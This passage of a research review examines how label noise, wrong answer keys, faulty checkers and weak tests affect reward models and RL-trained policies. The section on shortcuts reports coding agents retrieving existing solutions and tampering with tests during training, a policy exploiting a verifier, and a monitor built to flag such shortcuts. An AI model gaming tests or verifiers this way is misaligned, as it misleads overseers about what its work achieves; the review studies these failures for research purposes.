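| Half with the highest loss | 20.3%, 30.0% | 34.0%, 20.0% |
| Half with the most variable loss | 25.3%, 47.4% | 23.3%, 18.0% |

The best half of the labels trained a better policy than the full set did. Some of the high-loss labels look wrong, but a high loss doesn't show whether the labeler made a mistake, faced a difficult choice or applied a different criterion. In one high-loss pair, the user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery, and the label favours a plan for breaking in over a refusal. HH-RLHF mixes comparisons on helpfulness with comparisons on harmlessness, so the labeler might have chosen the burglary plan as the more helpful reply.

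### Discarding suspect labels

Selecting a reward model's training data by its own loss tends to keep the labels that agree with the model's existing mistakes. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this with Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side. At the start of each pass through the data, the method sorts the preference pairs from easy to hard by the gap between the two responses' scores. In each batch, each model then trains on the 70% to 80% of pairs on which the other model's loss is lowest.

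The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models, after training on HH-RLHF with different shares of flipped labels. The last three rows show results for robust losses, which keep every pair but change the training formula to limit the influence of false labels.

| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
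| Collaborative Reward Modeling | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| One model, sorted pairs, none discarded | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model, discarding by its own loss | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models, unsorted pairs | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
| Robust loss cDPO | 69.8% | 69.3% | 57.2% |
| Robust loss rDPO | 74.0% | 69.2% | 62.8% |
| Robust loss ROPO | 72.5% | 72.9% | 51.3% |

The method gains 11.1 points on the original labels and 9.9 points when 40% are flipped, so most of its advantage can't come from removing the flipped labels. Sorting the pairs without discarding any adds about seven points in both cases. All three robust losses help on the original labels, but they do worse than ordinary training when 40% are flipped.

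The policies are better evidence that discarding labels helps against noise. Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to DPO and compared the result with ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. With the original labels, their policy won 34% of comparisons and lost 28%. With 40% of the labels flipped, it won 51% and lost 14%.

Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which uses a single reward model and optimal transport, a method for pairing items from two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One collection is the labelled responses and the other is the reward model's current predictions. A pair's mismatch is large if the two texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM pairs only a fixed share of the data and leaves the labels with the largest mismatch out of the training step. The best share was about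 one minus the noise rate, so the developer needs a rough idea of what fraction of the labels are wrong.

SelectiveRM had a small effect on the policy after GRPO training. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.727 with an ordinary reward model and 0.745 with SelectiveRM. For LLaMA2-7B, the scores were 0.953 and 0.965. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM relies on correct labels being more consistent with one another than false ones. It may therefore keep false labels that follow a regular pattern.

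### Estimating an error rate for each label

Instead of discarding labels, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate how likely each one is to be wrong. They use data in which every response has its own label, 1 for good or 0 for bad, and they assume that a developer has verified a small share of the labels. In their experiments this share was 5%. The method has four steps:

1. A small network reads a prompt and response and predicts two error rates. μ is the chance that a good response of this kind was labelled bad, and ν is the chance that a bad one was labelled good.
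2. The method converts each untrusted label r into (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). This is the correction that Cai and colleagues apply to rewards, but with separate rates for each response.
3. Optimal transport pairs the corrected labels with trusted ones. A pairing costs more if the texts differ in meaning or the labels disagree. The network adjusts μ and ν to lower the total cost, which makes the corrected labels look more like the trusted labels of similar responses.
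4. The reward model trains on all the untrusted labels, using a loss that takes both error rates into account.

For example, suppose 30% of the untrusted labels for a certain kind of response are "good", but 50% of the trusted ones are. Rates of μ = 0.4 and ν = 0 would explain the difference, because 0.30 / 0.6 = 0.50. But so would μ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, because 0.20 / 0.4 is also 0.50, so the averages alone don't determine both rates. The paper's proof that the estimates approach the true rates therefore assumes, in effect, that the pairing can separate truly good responses from truly bad ones.

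In the fourth step, let ℓ₁ be the reward model's loss if the true label is 1 and ℓ₀ its loss if the true label is 0. For a response labelled good, CleanRM uses

[(1 − ν) × ℓ₁ − μ × ℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, the loss for a response labelled good is 1.29 × ℓ₁ − 0.29 × ℓ₀, and the loss for a response labelled bad is 1.14 × ℓ₀ − 0.14 × ℓ₁. A truly good response is labelled good 80% of the time and bad 20% of the time, so its average loss is ℓ₁. If the estimated rates are right, the reward model learns on average as if every label were correct.

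To test the method, the researchers flipped labels at rates that varied by response. They trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety ratings, then used these models to train two policies with GRPO. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a language model, judged whether the policies' answers were safe. The table compares CleanRM with uncorrected training, SelectiveRM and three other correction methods. R² measures how well a reward model predicts the correct test labels. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average.

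| Reward model | R² on test labels | HarmBench safety, Qwen3-8B | HarmBench safety, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.652 | 0.665 | 0.522 |
| FasTEN | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.611 |
| NDX | 0.757 | 0.705 | 0.635 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.648 |
| TrainRef | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.667 |
| CleanRM | 0.803 | 0.794 | 0.696 |

CleanRM raised the safety score by 0.13 for Qwen and 0.17 for Llama, the clearest gain for a trained policy among these studies. But the researchers did not report a policy trained on the unflipped labels, so we can't tell how much of the damage from the flipped labels CleanRM repaired. The judge also counted any refusal as safe, and the three benchmarks contained only harmful or adversarial requests, so the safety score would not have fallen if the policy had become less willing to answer ordinary questions.

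On HelpSteer, estimating a separate flip rate for each response raised R² to 0.343, compared with 0.100 for a single rate. This advantage comes partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers had given each response its own flip rate. No one has tested whether human labelers' flip rates vary in a way that the network can learn.

### Training only on reliable scores

Developers can also keep the reward model unchanged and use only some of its scores. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* that a reward model for code was more reliable when it gave a program a very high or very low score than a middling one. Their method samples several programs for each prompt and ranks them by score. One version trains the policy only on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring programs, and another only on the highest-scoring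 program and a random one of the rest.

They tested the method with a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HumanEval, MBPP and 160 problems from LeetCode programming contests. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1% | 73.8% | 25.2% |
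| PPO, several responses, all used | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| Best and random response | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Best and worst response | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |
| Best response only | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |

The fair comparison is with PPO that uses all the sampled responses, since sampling several responses already helps. The best-and-random version gained 2.7 points over that baseline on HumanEval (about four problems), 0.9 on MBPP (about three) and 3.2 on LeetCode (about five). The abstract gives larger figures, including 7.9% for HumanEval, but these match relative gains over other models and methods rather than over PPO. The researchers also reported each method's best result from five checkpoints, which makes small differences harder to trust.

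In a broader test, they trained a Doubao model on many kinds of task at once. Compared with ordinary PPO, filtration improved accuracy by 2.3 points on logic problems and 1.1 points on mathematics. On 3,933 code problems, accuracy was 0.2 points lower than with PPO, although filtration had improved code accuracy on a much smaller test.

Where filtration helps, cleaner scores may be only part of the reason. Keeping the best and worst responses also widens the spread of rewards, which by Razin and colleagues' argument can speed up learning by itself. Training on the best response alone removed that contrast and most of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

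### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

All these methods assume that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. The CleanRM results support this. The six reward models in that table rank in the same order by R² and by the safety of the policies they trained, and this order holds for both policies on two other safety benchmarks. But these reward models learned from the same dataset and differed mainly in how they handled false labels, and the link is weaker in other comparisons.

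A standard accuracy test can miss the damage from label noise. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipping 40% of the labels lowered an ordinary reward model's RewardBench accuracy by only 2.1 points, yet flipping just 30% reduced a policy's wins by about a third. Accuracy fell more on test pairs from HH-RLHF itself, from 68.1% to 60.0% at the 40% flip rate.

The filtration study measured the link more directly. Zhang, Shen and their co-authors calculated how well the reward model's scores predicted whether programs were correct, expressed as R², for two unfiltered and nine filtered versions of PPO. Across the eleven versions, the correlation between R² and the final HumanEval score is 0.80. It drops to 0.47 without the version that used only the best response, which did badly on both measures. The version with the highest HumanEval score had a lower R² than seven of the others.

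A mathematics experiment in the same paper goes against the assumption. The researchers trained Qwen1.5-7B with either a learned reward model or a program that compared the final answer with the key. The policy trained with the learned reward solved 84.1% of the problems in Ape210K, a set of Chinese school problems, compared with 82.1% for the policy trained with the answer key. On CMATH, another such set, the scores were 92.3% and 90.8%. Comparing final answers with the key was presumably more accurate, but it could only pass or fail a response. A learned reward gives graded scores, which can distinguish between two responses that are both right or both wrong. The program may also have rejected some correct answers, and the researchers did not measure its error rate.

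Lv and colleagues also found signs of diminishing returns when they compared three versions of one reward model. Accuracy therefore seems most useful for comparing similar reward models on the kind of responses the policy will write. For rewards of different types, or for test pairs unlike the policy's own responses, the only way to tell which reward is better is to train a policy with each.

### Biases that labelers and judges share

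Flipping labels at random lets researchers know exactly which ones are false, but these methods handle random errors best. If most labelers preferred long answers, both models in Collaborative Reward Modeling would learn that preference and neither would flag it. CleanRM could correct it only if the people who checked the trusted labels did not share the preference. In CleanRM's experiments, the trusted labels came from the same datasets as the rest. For UltraFeedback, those labels were ratings by GPT-4, so a perfect R² would mean only that the reward model agreed with GPT-4.

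Most of these studies also used a language model to judge the final policy. If the judge is also biased toward long answers, it will give the policy a higher score for the same bias that the cleaning failed to remove.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) addresses such biases more directly. An ordinary reward model adds up many features of a response, each with a fixed positive or negative weight. The paper's model uses only non-negative features and weights, treats both as uncertain, and pushes most of them towards zero unless the data strongly support them. This is meant to discard superficial features such as length. On a test set in which the worse responses were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for the paper's model.

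In a separate test, they flipped 10% to 40% of the labels but measured only the reward model's accuracy. Their policy experiments used PPO without added noise. Each of the two policies improved on five of eight benchmarks and got worse on three. One gained 39 points on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, while the other lost 12 points on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion.

Duan and colleagues also asked two people with doctorates to compare 50 pairs of responses from the trained policy and the model before PPO, without knowing which had written each response. One preferred the trained policy in 26 pairs and the earlier model in 21, while the other preferred the trained policy in 25 and the earlier model in 10. The comparison did not include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so even this human test did not measure the effect of the cleaner reward.

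## Experiments that clean answer keys, answer checkers and unit tests

A developer who finds a wrong answer key can usually replace it with the right one, while nobody can be certain how to correct a disputed preference label. Researchers can therefore test automatic rewards more directly, by repairing the reward, training again from the same starting model, and comparing the two policies. In some of these experiments the repair added more than ten points of accuracy, and in others it added almost nothing.

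### Wrong answer keys

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were all supposed to be wrong, and claimed that its MATH-500 score ended within about five points of the score from training on correct keys. The keys were the model's own supposedly wrong answers to problems in DeepScaleR, a mathematics collection. Zhu and Kang, who set out to check this claim, read 20 of the keys and found that eight were correct.

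They looked for the rest in stages. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, listed every valid answer to each problem, because the original key often gave only one. The Math-Verify library compared the supposedly wrong keys with that list, and GPT-5 then checked the remaining ones for matches that the library had missed. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's verdicts, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and tried again on a fresh sample. The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes.

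This search removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys, though it may have missed some correct keys. If only 16.4% of the original keys were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct keys only about 1% of the time.

Zhu and Kang then trained the same model with GRPO on correct keys and on truly wrong ones. With the wrong keys, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC (AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions). A reward that checked only whether the response put its answer in the required box did as well as the wrong keys or better, so the model learned nothing useful from the wrong keys beyond the format.

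Using random whole numbers as answer keys did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. GRPO's normalisation may explain part of this. If only one response in a group of 16 matches a random key by chance, it gets an advantage of +3.87.

Wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes are harmful because the policy already tends to produce those answers. The policy earned about 2.5 times as much reward from the wrong keys as from the correct ones, and its choices narrowed faster. With several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model, while the policy trained on correct keys scored above it.

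The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. A developer who corrects a dataset in which 10% of the keys are wrong might therefore gain a point or two. The hidden correct keys seem to explain only part of the disagreement with Shao and colleagues. If the loss grows evenly, making the last 16.4% of the keys wrong should lower the score by about 1.5 points, but the two studies differ by about four points. Other differences in training or scoring probably account for the rest.

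Changing the algorithm did not make up for wrong answer keys. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO. One was Dr. GRPO, and another was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, given the true error rate. The other three changed how the algorithm samples prompts, reweights responses or limits its updates. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys, and none beat GRPO trained on the same wrong keys by more than two points on every benchmark.

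### Database queries with human mistakes

Those wrong keys came from a model, so Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people, using BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference SQL query. A response earns the reward if its query returns the same result as the reference. The researchers drew 600 training items at random. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked each one, and they corrected 372 items, or 62%.

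The researchers trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected 600 items. To keep mistakes in the test from distorting the comparison, they scored the models on a version of BIRD's test set in which others had corrected 161 of 498 items. Training on the corrected items raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points over training on the original ones. Forward correction on the original items did not help consistently, and models trained that way scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected items.

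This is the clearest evidence that repairing naturally occurring errors can improve training, and it required people to review only 600 items. But the repair both stopped the reward from favouring wrong queries and raised the number of sound training items from 228 to 600. A run on only the 228 items that needed no correction would show how much of the gain a developer could get by discarding the faulty ones.

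### Checkers that reject correct answers

When the answer key is right but a rule-based checker rejects correct answers, a developer can add a second check. TinyV, the small language model from Cai and colleagues' experiments, re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. Answers that the rules accept earn the reward immediately.

The rules almost never accept a wrong answer, so nearly all the false positives in this arrangement come from TinyV. Suppose the rules reject 10.4% of correct answers, as in the MATH-500 audit, and accept no wrong ones. If TinyV reverses 90% of the wrongful rejections and 2% of the correct rejections, the false-negative rate falls to 1%, the false-positive rate rises to 2%, and J rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

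Gupta and Joshi report that repairing these rejections raised a policy's score from 51.82 to 54.46. Without the repair, the policy learned more slowly and then settled at a lower level. Random errors of this size should mostly slow learning. The lower final level makes sense if the checker rejects every correct answer to certain prompts, because the policy then learns nothing from those prompts. Such repairs don't reliably help, though, and the same kind left three of Cai and colleagues' four models below the rule-based baseline.

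A developer could instead train a language model to do all the checking. Such a verifier can recognise far more equivalent answers than the rules can, but Huang and colleagues found that this did not make it a safe reward. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy trained with rules ended at a lower level than it could have reached. With a fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its judgement, the reward began to rise without a matching rise in true accuracy near step 450, because the policy had found text that the verifier wrongly accepted. A verifier that only gave a score did not have this problem in the same study. Using a model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject doesn't remove the danger, because the rules reject meaningless answers and so pass them on to the model.

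### More tests for short programs

For code, the obvious repair is to add tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two groups of training runs that differed only in the tests that supplied the reward. One group used the original MBPP tests, about three per problem. The other replaced them with the extra tests from EvalPlus, about 105 per problem. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the size of loss that would count as important before seeing the results.

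In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps and repeated each condition five times. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stronger tests. Zhang then used extra tests to evaluate both groups on 292 held-out problems. The policies trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval of −0.42 to 0.74, well within the chosen limit of 1.5 points.

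An estimate of J may explain why the difference was so small. About half of the programs sampled during training failed the extra tests, and about 9% of all sampled programs failed the extra tests but passed the original ones. The original tests therefore accepted nearly a fifth of the programs that failed the extra tests. If the extra tests were always right, J was about 0.8.

Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that only 48% were truly wrong. The others failed because of faulty tests, inputs the problem did not allow, time limits or differences in convention. Counting only the truly wrong programs raises J to about 0.9.

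If the errors acted like random ones, J values between 0.8 and 0.9 would slow learning by very roughly 10% to 20%. Both groups gained only about two points on the held-out problems, so the expected loss is 0.2 to 0.4 points, close to the measured 0.20. The original tests were better than their error count suggested, and training improved scores too little for the remaining errors to reduce the gain much. The small gain also makes the result less reassuring than it first appears, because a loss of 0.75 points, which Zhang's data can't exclude, would be more than a third of it.

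Zhang also checked whether the harm was concentrated in particular kinds of problem. On held-out problems where the original tests were weak, the stronger tests gave an advantage of 1.60 points. But a few problems accounted for most of this advantage, and in a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the stronger tests did worse by 1.39 points.

The stronger tests did make the training reward a more accurate measure of progress. Anyone judging the policy by the reward from the original tests would have overestimated its performance. Scoring the policy on problems outside the training set corrected most of that overestimate without any change to the reward.

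### Discarding tasks with unsound tests

Writing better tests for every task in a large codebase is slow, so many developers drop the suspect tasks instead. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of dropping them by training Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on tasks built from existing code. For each task, they removed a piece of functionality, had the model rewrite it, and scored the result with hidden tests.

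In the researchers' full procedure, the tests had to fail on the incomplete code in two fresh runs and pass on the original code in four. One AI agent searched each task for leftovers that would reveal the answer. Another agent reviewed four attempts at the task and compared its own judgement of each one with the test results. Finally, the researchers kept only tasks on which a strong model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

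The table gives the results for the full set of tasks, two random subsets of it, and a larger set that had not been cleaned or filtered. DeepSWE is an outside benchmark of software repairs, and the last column covers 200 held-out tasks from the same procedure.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |
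| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |

Training on the full filtered set raised the DeepSWE score by 11.7 points, compared with 7.1 points for the unfiltered set. On a third test, SWE-Bench Pro, the model trained on the filtered set scored only 0.59 points higher than the one trained on the unfiltered set.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. The learning curves run to step 70, and if each step used 32 tasks, as the reported batch size suggests, training drew at most 2,240 tasks, so neither the 3,000-task set nor the full set would have run out. The two sets' DeepSWE scores still differ by 2.7 points, which suggests roughly how much such scores can vary between runs.

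Better tests are only part of the explanation, because the filters also removed tasks that the screening model always solved or never solved. Such tasks rarely provide a training signal for GRPO, so dropping them saves computation even when their tests are perfect. Ye and colleagues did not measure each filter's effect separately.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) filtered out coding tasks with the kind of mismatch between instructions and tests that OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified. The tasks came from real changes to public code. An AI agent explored each codebase and judged whether the instructions gave enough information to do the work and whether the tests checked what the instructions requested. Some instructions referred to private discussions that no model could read, and some tests required the original programmer's misspellings.

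The team compared the agent's verdicts with people's. The best version for judging whether tests matched their instructions was right in 76% of its positive verdicts and found 87% of the cases that people had marked positive. The filter leaves some unsound tasks in place and discards some good ones. It still helped interpret failures, because unsound tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved. A developer who keeps such tasks because they look difficult may be using most of the computation on tests that no correct solution can pass.

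Training an internal Qwen model with reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and about the same results on SWE-bench Verified. The Qwen Team published these results as training curves without final figures, so they are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Shortcuts that pass sound tests

A task with clear instructions and fair tests can still reward the wrong behaviour, because tests check only the finished code. An agent with access to tools may copy a published solution, alter the tests, or write code that fits only the examples it can see. The Qwen Team had removed later changes from each project's history and turned off network access where the task did not need it, but some shortcuts remained.

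On the training tasks, the policy passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts, 72.3% of those in which it retrieved an existing solution, and 47.3% of those in which it tampered with the tests. Agents may tamper more on difficult tasks, so the 47.3% figure doesn't prove that tampering lowers the chance of passing. But training tends to reinforce a shortcut that accompanies success, even a rare one like retrieval, which occurred in 4.3% of attempts.

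The team therefore added a monitor that read the record of each attempt, including commands, file changes and network use, and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined new attempts, and the team added any recurring shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

The table compares policies trained with and without the monitor. A flagged pass is a solution that passed the tests but came from an attempt where the monitor found a shortcut. The last column adds flagged and unflagged passes.

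| Benchmark | Unflagged passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.2% → 60.5% | 28.6% → 0.6% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

The monitored policy passed fewer tests, but almost none of its passes used shortcuts that the monitor could recognise. Without the monitor, unflagged passes fell sharply late in training while total passes stayed high. Gao and colleagues found similar over-optimization with reward models, but here the reward came from running real tests.

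The 20-point rise in unflagged passes is probably larger than the improvement in programming skill. The measure counts a copied solution as a failure, even though the policy may have been able to write its own. Running both policies with the shortcuts blocked would give a fairer comparison. The same monitor also shaped the training and defined which passes were clean, so a pass that used a shortcut it could not recognise would count as clean.

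### Learning only from failures

The training algorithm can treat passes and failures differently if only passes are unreliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers programming problems with only two or three example tests available. A program that fails one of these tests must be wrong if the test is correct. But among the untrained model's programs that passed, 20% to 26% were wrong on two benchmarks and about 65% were wrong on a third, TACO.

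Their method, NOPO, gives accepted responses no direct reinforcement. For each rejected response, it lowers the loss

(2 / β) × log(1 + e^(β × Δ)), where Δ = log π(response) − log π_ref(response)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model before training, so Δ is zero at the start and becomes negative as the response gets less likely. The strength of the push is 2σ(β × Δ), which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as Δ falls. With β = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the push halves once the whole response is about 60,000 times less likely than before training. For a 500-token response, this happens when each token's probability falls by an average of only about 2%.

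NOPO also multiplies the push by the share of the group that passed. In a group of eight with two passes, each of the six rejected programs gets a quarter of the full push. If all eight fail, the method makes no update, because the failures don't show what the policy should write instead. On the larger of two models, Qwen3-8B, adding this weight raised the average share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 49.4% to 52.1%.

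The table gives the share of problems that the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, solved at least once in a given number of attempts. A solution counted as correct if it passed the full test suite, which the training reward did not use.

| Benchmark and training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, untrained | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| CodeContests, GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
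| CodeContests, NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, untrained | 26.0% | 34.4% | 42.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, GRPO | 29.4% | 36.2% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, NOPO | 25.3% | 39.6% | 50.9% |

NOPO solved many more problems than GRPO when given many attempts, but GRPO was more often right on the first. GRPO was therefore the better choice for a user who wants one program, despite its false positives.

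The table covers the same problems these models trained on, though they trained without the full tests. With 16 attempts, NOPO also kept its advantage on problems from other collections. After training on CodeContests, it solved an average of 29.5% of problems on three other benchmarks, compared with 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

It is less clear that the advantage comes from avoiding false positives. Lowering the probability of rejected responses raises the probability of everything else, including wrong programs that pass. Averaged over many samples, NOPO's first updates point in roughly the same direction as updates that reward every accepted response equally. The methods differ more in how they treat individual responses in a group. GRPO makes the sampled responses that pass more likely, which concentrates the policy on a few solutions, while under NOPO the policy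 can still find others.

The gains also fit this explanation better. The smaller model gained 6.7 points over GRPO on CodeContests, where 21% of accepted programs were wrong, and 3.6 points on TACO, where 65% were wrong. If NOPO worked mainly by ignoring false positives, the gain should have been larger on TACO than on CodeContests. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy on the full test suites, so their results don't show how much of the harm from weak tests NOPO undid.

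NOPO also needs many answers that are reliably marked wrong. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, each model judged its own answers and flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. NOPO then scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points lower with the larger. Failure labels would be less reliable on benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found many tests that reject correct solutions.

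### Why some repairs pay more than others

A wrong answer key can make J negative on its prompt, so correcting the key can reverse the direction of learning on that prompt. When an MBPP problem has too few tests, a correct program still earns full reward, and adding tests only removes the reward for some wrong programs.

False positives do more harm when one habit earns them on many prompts. An agent that learns to copy existing solutions, for example, can benefit on every task that has one. The wrongly rewarded programs in Zhang's study shared no such habit. On the problem that produced the most false rewards, all 55 of the truly wrong programs were different, and on most of the problems with persistent errors, the untrained models already gave the same wrong outputs. The share of rewards going to programs that failed the extra tests stayed near 15% throughout the 400 steps. Runs of 800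 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in this share, although for one model the test was too weak to rule it out.

That result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. An agent with a whole codebase and a set of tools has more chances to find a general shortcut than a small model writing a ten-line function. The Qwen Team had to keep adding new shortcuts to its list as training continued.

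Developers can find some of the worst test faults before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted where false rewards would fall during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Half of the false rewards came from 18 of the 250 problems. Someone still has to read the failures before changing the original tests, because the extra tests were also wrong on some of the same problems.

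## Code: test results compared with learned reward models

Repairing unreliable test suites takes a lot of labour. Some developers instead train a reward model on the test results and use it to score the policy's programs. DeepSeek did this in 2024 for its programming model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 because its researchers considered raw feedback from compilers and tests too noisy to use directly.

A reward model trained on faulty test results can be more accurate than those results if the faults differ from one problem to the next. For example, a test suite that contains only sorted lists will wrongly accept a duplicate-removal function that compares only neighbouring numbers. If the suites for similar problems include unsorted lists, most functions like this will fail them, and the reward model may learn to give this function a low score too. But if nearly every suite lacks unsorted lists, the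 reward model will learn to accept such functions. The reward model also makes its own mistakes because it reads programs without running them.

Such a reward model is trained as in RLHF, but on data showing which programs did better on tests instead of which ones people preferred. Comparing it with direct test results therefore compares two ways of using the same measurements, and is only weak evidence about whether measurements make better rewards than human preferences.

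### Short programs

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) automatically generated test cases for existing coding questions, sampled programs for each question, and paired programs with different pass rates to train a reward model. Using the reward model to pick the best of 32 programs raised average scores by 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They also report that 80 steps of reinforcement learning improved the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder by over 25% on HumanEval and 6% on MBPP, both with EvalPlus's stronger tests.

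Picking the best of 32 finished programs is a less demanding test of a reward model than training a policy with it, because the policy can adapt to the reward model's mistakes during training. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. For each policy, one run gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the other runs used learned reward models.

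The CodeScaler paper trained its own reward model, also called CodeScaler, on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote while it was being trained on test results. Each pair had a preferred program that passed every test and a rejected program that failed at least one. The paper also used correct-looking programs written for other problems as rejected examples. It compared CodeScaler with two other reward models, AceCodeRM-7B, from Zeng and colleagues' project, and SkyworkRM, a general-purpose model.

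The table gives the average share of correct programs on four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and problems from the contest site Codeforces.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.96% | 31.79% |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33% | 35.08% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19% | 38.17% |
| Test results | 37.01% | 39.12% |
| CodeScaler | 38.56% | 43.35% |

Training with CodeScaler, a reward model whose labels came from tests, produced a better policy than using those tests as the reward. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeScaler scored a passing program above a failing one 87.9% of the time, so if the tests are right, it produced the better policy despite being the noisier reward.

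Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to graded scores, which distinguish between programs that all pass or all fail. Another possible explanation is that CodeScaler corrects some of the tests' mistakes, in which case its lead should grow when the tests get worse. The researchers' runs on KodCode and rStarCoder, two larger collections with automatically generated tests, allow a rough check. With the smaller policy, CodeScaler led by 1.72 points on KodCode and 0.64 on rStarCoder, compared with 1.55 on DeepCoder. With the larger policy, it led by 1.71 and 2.18 points, compared with 4.23. The lead did not consistently grow on the generated tests, so these runs give little support to the idea that CodeScaler corrects the tests' mistakes.

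The quality of the tests still matters when they label the reward model's training data. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of CodeScaler on programs labelled by KodCode's tests, then used each version to train a policy on rStarCoder. The policy trained with the KodCode version scored lower on all three benchmarks they report. On Codeforces it scored 11.58%, compared with 15.95% for the policy trained with the original version and 13.19% for the one trained with rStarCoder's own tests. KodCode's problems differ from DeepCoder's in other ways, but the result fits the expectation that errors in the labels carry over to the reward model.

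Training with either of the two rival reward models gave worse results than training with tests, though part of SkyworkRM's gap came from the set-up. A program that can't be parsed automatically fails a test run, but a reward model may give it a high score. For CodeScaler, the researchers set the reward to 0 if a response contained several separate code blocks or code with a syntax error. They converted the score z of every other program to ln(1 + e^z), which is always above 0. A raw score of −3 becomes about 0.05, and a raw score of 4 becomes about 4.02. SkyworkRM ran without these safeguards in the main comparison. Adding them raised the smaller policy's average from 29.3% to 32.0%, which narrowed the gap with the tests from 7.7 points to 5.0.

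AceCodeRM's results depended on the kind of problem. The larger policy scored 5.8 points higher on MBPP's short exercises when trained with AceCodeRM than when trained with test results, but 7.4 points lower on Codeforces. AceCodeRM was trained on generated tests, while the test results came from DeepCoder's verified tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a reward model.

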